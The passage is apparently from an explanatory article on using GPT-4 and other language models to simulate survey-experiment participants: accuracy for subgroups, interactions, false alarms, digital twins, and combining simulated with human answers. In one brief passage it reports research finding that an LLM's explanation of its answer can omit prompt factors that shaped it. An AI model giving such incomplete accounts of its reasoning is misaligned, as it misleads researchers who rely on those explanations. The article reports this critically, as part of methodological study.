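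Suppose effects vary across experiments with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and one group's effects differ from the overall effects with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a forecaster knew every overall effect and assumed this group was no different, the forecasts would still have a correlation of 6/√(6² + 1²) = 0.99 with the group's actual effects. So GPT-4's predictions could reach a correlation of 0.85 for Black participants without capturing any of the ways their reactions differ from other people's.

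A harder test is to predict the differences themselves, such as how much more a message moves Democrats than Republicans. GPT-4 did much worse at this, with adjusted correlations of 0.17 for gender, 0.55 for ethnicity and 0.41 for party. Like the 0.96 for the vaccine posts, these figures are uncertain because the data contain so few real differences. They still give little support for using simulations to target messages. In the invented bridge example, the jobs message moved the simulated Republican by 8 pp and the simulated Democrat by 4 pp. A county that sent the jobs leaflet only to Republican neighbourhoods for that reason would be relying on the kind of prediction GPT-4 makes least well.

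### Interactions and false alarms

A difference of this kind is an interaction, meaning that the size of one effect depends on something else, such as the reader's party or a second treatment. Other researchers have also found that LLMs reproduce interactions less often than main effects. Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, according to *The AI interviewer* (Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues, 2026). *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites later figures from the same project of 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which tested published findings about the effects of media, reports a wider gap. Its simulated participants reproduced 76% of the main effects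 (84 of 111) and 27% of the interactions (6 of 22).

The models' errors probably explain only part of this. Human studies also reproduce interactions less reliably than overall effects, because interactions are harder to measure. To compare a treatment's effect on women with its effect on men, a researcher has to split the sample in half and subtract one noisy estimate from another. This doubles the standard error, so detecting a difference takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Some of the published interactions that GPT-4 failed to reproduce may therefore not be real.

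Cui and colleagues also tested for false alarms, which the 90% success rate at predicting directions in the main archive barely reflects. Hullman and colleagues report that, depending on the model, LLMs produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among humans. A model that finds an effect about 80% of the time when people show one, and about as often when they don't, provides almost no information about whether an effect exists. The significance test is part of the problem, because a researcher can simulate thousands of participants at little cost, and with enough of them even a tiny quirk of the model becomes statistically significant. The predicted effect size is more useful than the significance level, though it needs rescaling.

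A simulation's accuracy can depend on the topic of a study as well as on who takes part. In Cui and colleagues' work, the share of main effects the models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Developers train their models to be careful on these topics, which may make simulated people more tactful than real ones. A simulation that is accurate for Black participants across an archive of mixed topics therefore may not predict the results of an experiment on racial prejudice.

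### When simulated people are caricatures

In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that AI-generated survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. In research that Hullman and colleagues review, LLMs playing members of a group sounded more like outsiders' idea of the group than like its members. The models were also less consistent when playing someone whose views did not fit the profile, such as a conservative who is open to immigration.

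A simulated experiment can still estimate a message's effect accurately when the model caricatures a group. If the simulated Republicans are 10 pp too hostile to the bridge tax whether or not they have read a message, the error cancels when the county subtracts one average from the other. This may be why GPT-4 can predict treatment effects well even though LLMs often misstate what groups believe. But the error remains if it changes how much a message can shift support. If a simulation puts support among Democrats at 97%, no message can raise it by more than 3 pp, while real support of 80% would leave room for a rise of 20 pp.

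Simulated answers also vary too little, which the four authors list among the limits of their method. This need not affect the difference between two averages, but it distorts anything that depends on the spread of answers. Suppose a simulation correctly predicts an effect of 4 pp, but its answers have a standard deviation of 10 pp, while human answers have one of 25 pp. Using the usual sample-size formula, the researcher would recruit 98 people per group when the study needs about 610. Taking the standard deviation from an earlier human survey is safer, even if that survey asked a slightly different question.

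Changing the prompt can help. Nicole Meister, a graduate student at Stanford, and her colleagues got more human-like variation by asking a model to simulate 30 people's answers at once or to describe the likely distribution in words (Miller). They did better still by first showing the model how the group had answered a related question. This worked better for opinions than for preferences, because knowing someone's view of self-driving cars helps predict their view of technology, while knowing that they like war books does little to predict whether they enjoy mysteries.

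### Settings outside the tests

All the samples in the main archive were American. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* reviews research finding that models typically predict opinions best in Western, English-speaking and richer countries. That research is about predicting what people believe, not how far a message moves them, but both tasks rely on what the model has learned about a population. There is little reason to assume that the American correlations apply in a country without much online text in its own language, though a health ministry there would have good reason to want cheap simulations.

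Even within the United States, Hewitt and his co-authors did not test accuracy by education, or for people who belong to several groups at once, such as older Black Republicans. A small group can react unusually without affecting the results for any of the larger groups it belongs to. Bickley adds that simulations may be least accurate on new issues and fast-moving events, and for marginalised communities and others whom online data represent poorly.

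The four authors also worry about how routine simulation would affect research. Researchers who screen their ideas with a model will run more of the experiments it rates highly. If many laboratories use the same few models, they may all drop the same ideas, and later archives will contain mostly studies that a model predicted would work. New models would then look more accurate, because researchers had stopped testing the treatments that models were likely to get wrong. Laboratories could guard against this by including in each study one or two treatments that the model ranks low.

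### Hewitt on when to trust a simulation

Speaking for himself, Hewitt told Miller in July 2025 that simulations could do harm if people used them to replace human experiments, or used them in ways that nobody had validated well. Validation here means checking simulated results against human results in a setting close to the intended use. He said users should ask whether their case is close enough to the cases where researchers have already checked the model. He did not think there was "that level of confidence quite yet" in most instances.

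Hewitt's question about closeness is difficult to answer because nobody has a good measure of how close two experiments are. An American survey about a water tax is obviously closer to the bridge example than a field experiment on gym attendance. It is less obvious whether a survey about racial prejudice is close to one about taxes, and Cui and colleagues' results suggest that the difference matters a lot.

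He also thinks that newer models are harder to vet. Their training data include more of the published studies, and some models can search the web for results during a test. Hewitt's interviewer reports that researchers may need an archive of unpublished studies that have never been online, but other scientists could not read those results while they were held back. Researchers could instead wait for new results, as Vivalt did for her economics forecasts, but they would then need a new set of studies for each new model.

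### Why past accuracy does not guarantee the next result

Hullman and colleagues have a more basic objection to treating simulated participants as a replacement for real ones. Agreement with earlier experiments, in their view, cannot guarantee that a new simulated result is right, even when the model's answers are usually accurate. The reason is visible in how a simulated effect is made up:

simulated effect = true effect + (average error with the message − average error without it)

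Suppose the simulated answers are 1 percentage point (pp) too high among people who read a message and 1 pp too low among those who did not. These errors are small and average to zero across the sample, but they make the estimated effect 2 pp too large. If the true effect is 2 pp, the simulation gives an estimate of 4 pp.

Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration that such errors can badly distort an analysis. A model labeled data with 90% accuracy, but a regression that used those labels gave an estimate that was off by roughly 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

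A researcher who wants to replace human answers with simulated ones therefore needs to know that the model did not train on the study's material and that its errors do not differ between conditions. Developers of commercial models rarely release their training data, so it is hard to check what a model trained on, although it cannot have seen a study that was produced after its training ended. Checking whether the errors differ is harder still, because it requires human answers from both conditions, which means running the experiment that the simulation was supposed to replace.

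The test on 70 experiments still has value. A review of 53 studies that compared LLMs with human subjects found that only Hewitt and his co-authors had also compared the model's predictions for new experiments with people's predictions. Their archive gives a fair idea of the average error in similar American surveys. That is enough for a forecast, but someone reporting a finding about human behaviour has to defend a particular result, and the average error across other studies cannot show that it is correct.

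Researchers can get much closer to a guarantee by defining in advance which cases they care about. A campaign with 200 possible messages could choose 40 at random, test them on people, and use the results to estimate how well the model predicts all 200. Because the 40 are chosen at random, they represent the rest, and the estimate remains valid even if the model has seen some of the messages before. If the campaign also uses human results to improve its prompt, it has to measure accuracy on different messages. The estimate directly answers Hewitt's question about closeness, but only for those 200 messages and the population tested.

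### Forecasts, measurements and explanations

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, is sceptical of simulated respondents in general but sees nothing wrong with using a model to make predictions. An election forecaster doesn't have to talk to voters, and anyone can check the forecast against the vote count. He contrasts this with measurement, which has to be tied to something that exists and can be quantified. A simulated experiment works well as a forecast of what a human experiment would find. If a company reports simulated answers as public opinion, it is presenting a forecast as a measurement, and the forecast may never be checked.

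Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, two American scholars, warn of "illusions of understanding", in which useful-looking AI output leads people to overestimate what they understand. Bickley applies this to simulated experiments, because a good forecast may give no insight into what caused the result. Asking the model for its reasons may make the illusion worse. Hullman and colleagues note that an LLM's explanation can omit parts of the prompt that systematically affected its answer. County officials might read a fluent explanation of why safety matters more to residents than jobs, with no evidence for it except the forecast it was meant to explain.

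How serious this is depends on the purpose. A county choosing a leaflet doesn't need an explanation as long as the forecast is good. A psychologist studying whether fear or self-interest changes people's minds does need one, because the model may be repeating the theory under test from its training text. The results of human experiments also have to be interpreted, but the researcher can design a new experiment to distinguish between two explanations, and the participants' answers don't depend on what earlier papers concluded.

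### Digital twins

Some researchers try to simulate particular people instead of typical ones. They give a model someone's interview or earlier survey answers, and the resulting "digital twin" predicts what that person would say. Park, Willer and others built agents from interviews with 1,052 people. The agents matched those people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, according to Stanford's *AI and Behavioral Science*. A similar project by Toubia and colleagues reached 88% for behavioural economics experiments, according to Hullman and colleagues.

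Later work is less favourable. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes five systematic distortions. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports on a study in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a twin can score highly by giving popular answers. Suppose people repeat their own earlier answer 80% of the time, and 60% of them choose the most common answer to each question. A model that always gives the most common answer would be right 60% of the time, which is 75% of people's own accuracy, without using any information about individuals.

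Simulated treatment effects can be accurate even when digital twins predict individuals poorly, because errors about individuals partly cancel in an average. Errors that all the simulated people share remain, but interviews may reduce some of them. Park and colleagues found smaller differences in accuracy between racial and ideological groups when they used interviews instead of demographic descriptions. Hewitt and his co-authors gave GPT-4 demographic descriptions. Using interviews would require researchers to interview people before simulating them.

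### Combining simulated and human answers

David Broska, a sociologist at Stanford and a co-author of the paper by Hullman and colleagues, has developed a way to use simulated answers without having to trust them. The researcher runs the experiment on a sample of people, simulates those same people, and also simulates a much larger group from the same population. A method called prediction-powered inference then uses the human sample to correct the simulation. In its simplest form,

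corrected effect = simulated effect in the large group + (human effect − simulated effect in the human sample)

Suppose the simulation predicts an effect of 10 pp in the large group. In a pilot study, the effect is 5 pp among the human participants, but the simulation predicts 9 pp for them. The corrected estimate is 10 + (5 − 9) = 6 pp.

The same sum can be written as 5 + (10 − 9), so the simulation adds only 1 pp to the human estimate of 5 pp. It adds this because it predicts that the pilot's participants are slightly harder to persuade than the population as a whole. The model's large overestimate cancels out because it appears in both simulated figures. Researchers can also multiply the adjustment by a weight, usually written λ. A weight of 0 leaves the estimate at 5 pp, and a weight of 1 gives 6 pp. Methods for choosing the weight reduce it when the predictions are poor. With a well-chosen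 weight, the combined estimate should be at least as precise as the human one in large samples.

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between each person's real answer and the simulated answer for the same person. With the best weight and a very large simulated group, a study needs a fraction 1 − ρ² of the participants it would otherwise need:

| Correlation between individual answers (ρ) | People needed to match a human-only study of 1,000 |
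|---|---|
| 0.20 | 960 |
| 0.35 | 878 |
| 0.50 | 750 |
| 0.70 | 510 |

The correlation of 0.85 from the main archive does not belong in this table because it compares average effects across experiments, while ρ compares individual people within one experiment. Individuals are much harder to predict, because people often answer the same question differently on different days and a short demographic profile leaves out most of what makes them disagree. When the model knows only a person's age, sex and party, ordinary statistical adjustment for those traits may save nearly as many participants as the model's predictions would.

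So far, adding simulated responses has only slightly reduced the number of human responses needed. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, and the result was as precise as one from at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, adjusted for the size of the simulated group, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.35. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys and increased the effective sample size by up to 14%.

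In a small pilot, a gain of this size hardly matters. With 150 people per group and answers that have a standard deviation of 25 pp, the human estimate of 5 pp has a margin of error of about 5.7 pp. With a ρ of 0.35, adding simulated answers would reduce that margin to about 5.3 pp, so the county still could not rule out an effect of zero. In a large study, the human sample may already be precise enough, and Hullman and colleagues question whether the extra complexity is worthwhile. They see a better case for the method when precision matters a great deal and participants are expensive, as in trials of health interventions. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several such methods improve precision, and provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between human answers and predictions.

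Readers can judge a simulated or combined study only if they know how the researchers used the model. GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist that 72 authors published in Nature Human Behaviour, covers transparency, reproducibility and ethics in behavioural research with LLMs. Willer, one of Hewitt's co-authors, and Crockett, a prominent critic of simulated participants, are among the 72. Full reporting matters because a researcher can try dozens of prompts in an afternoon and publish only the one that gave the expected effect.
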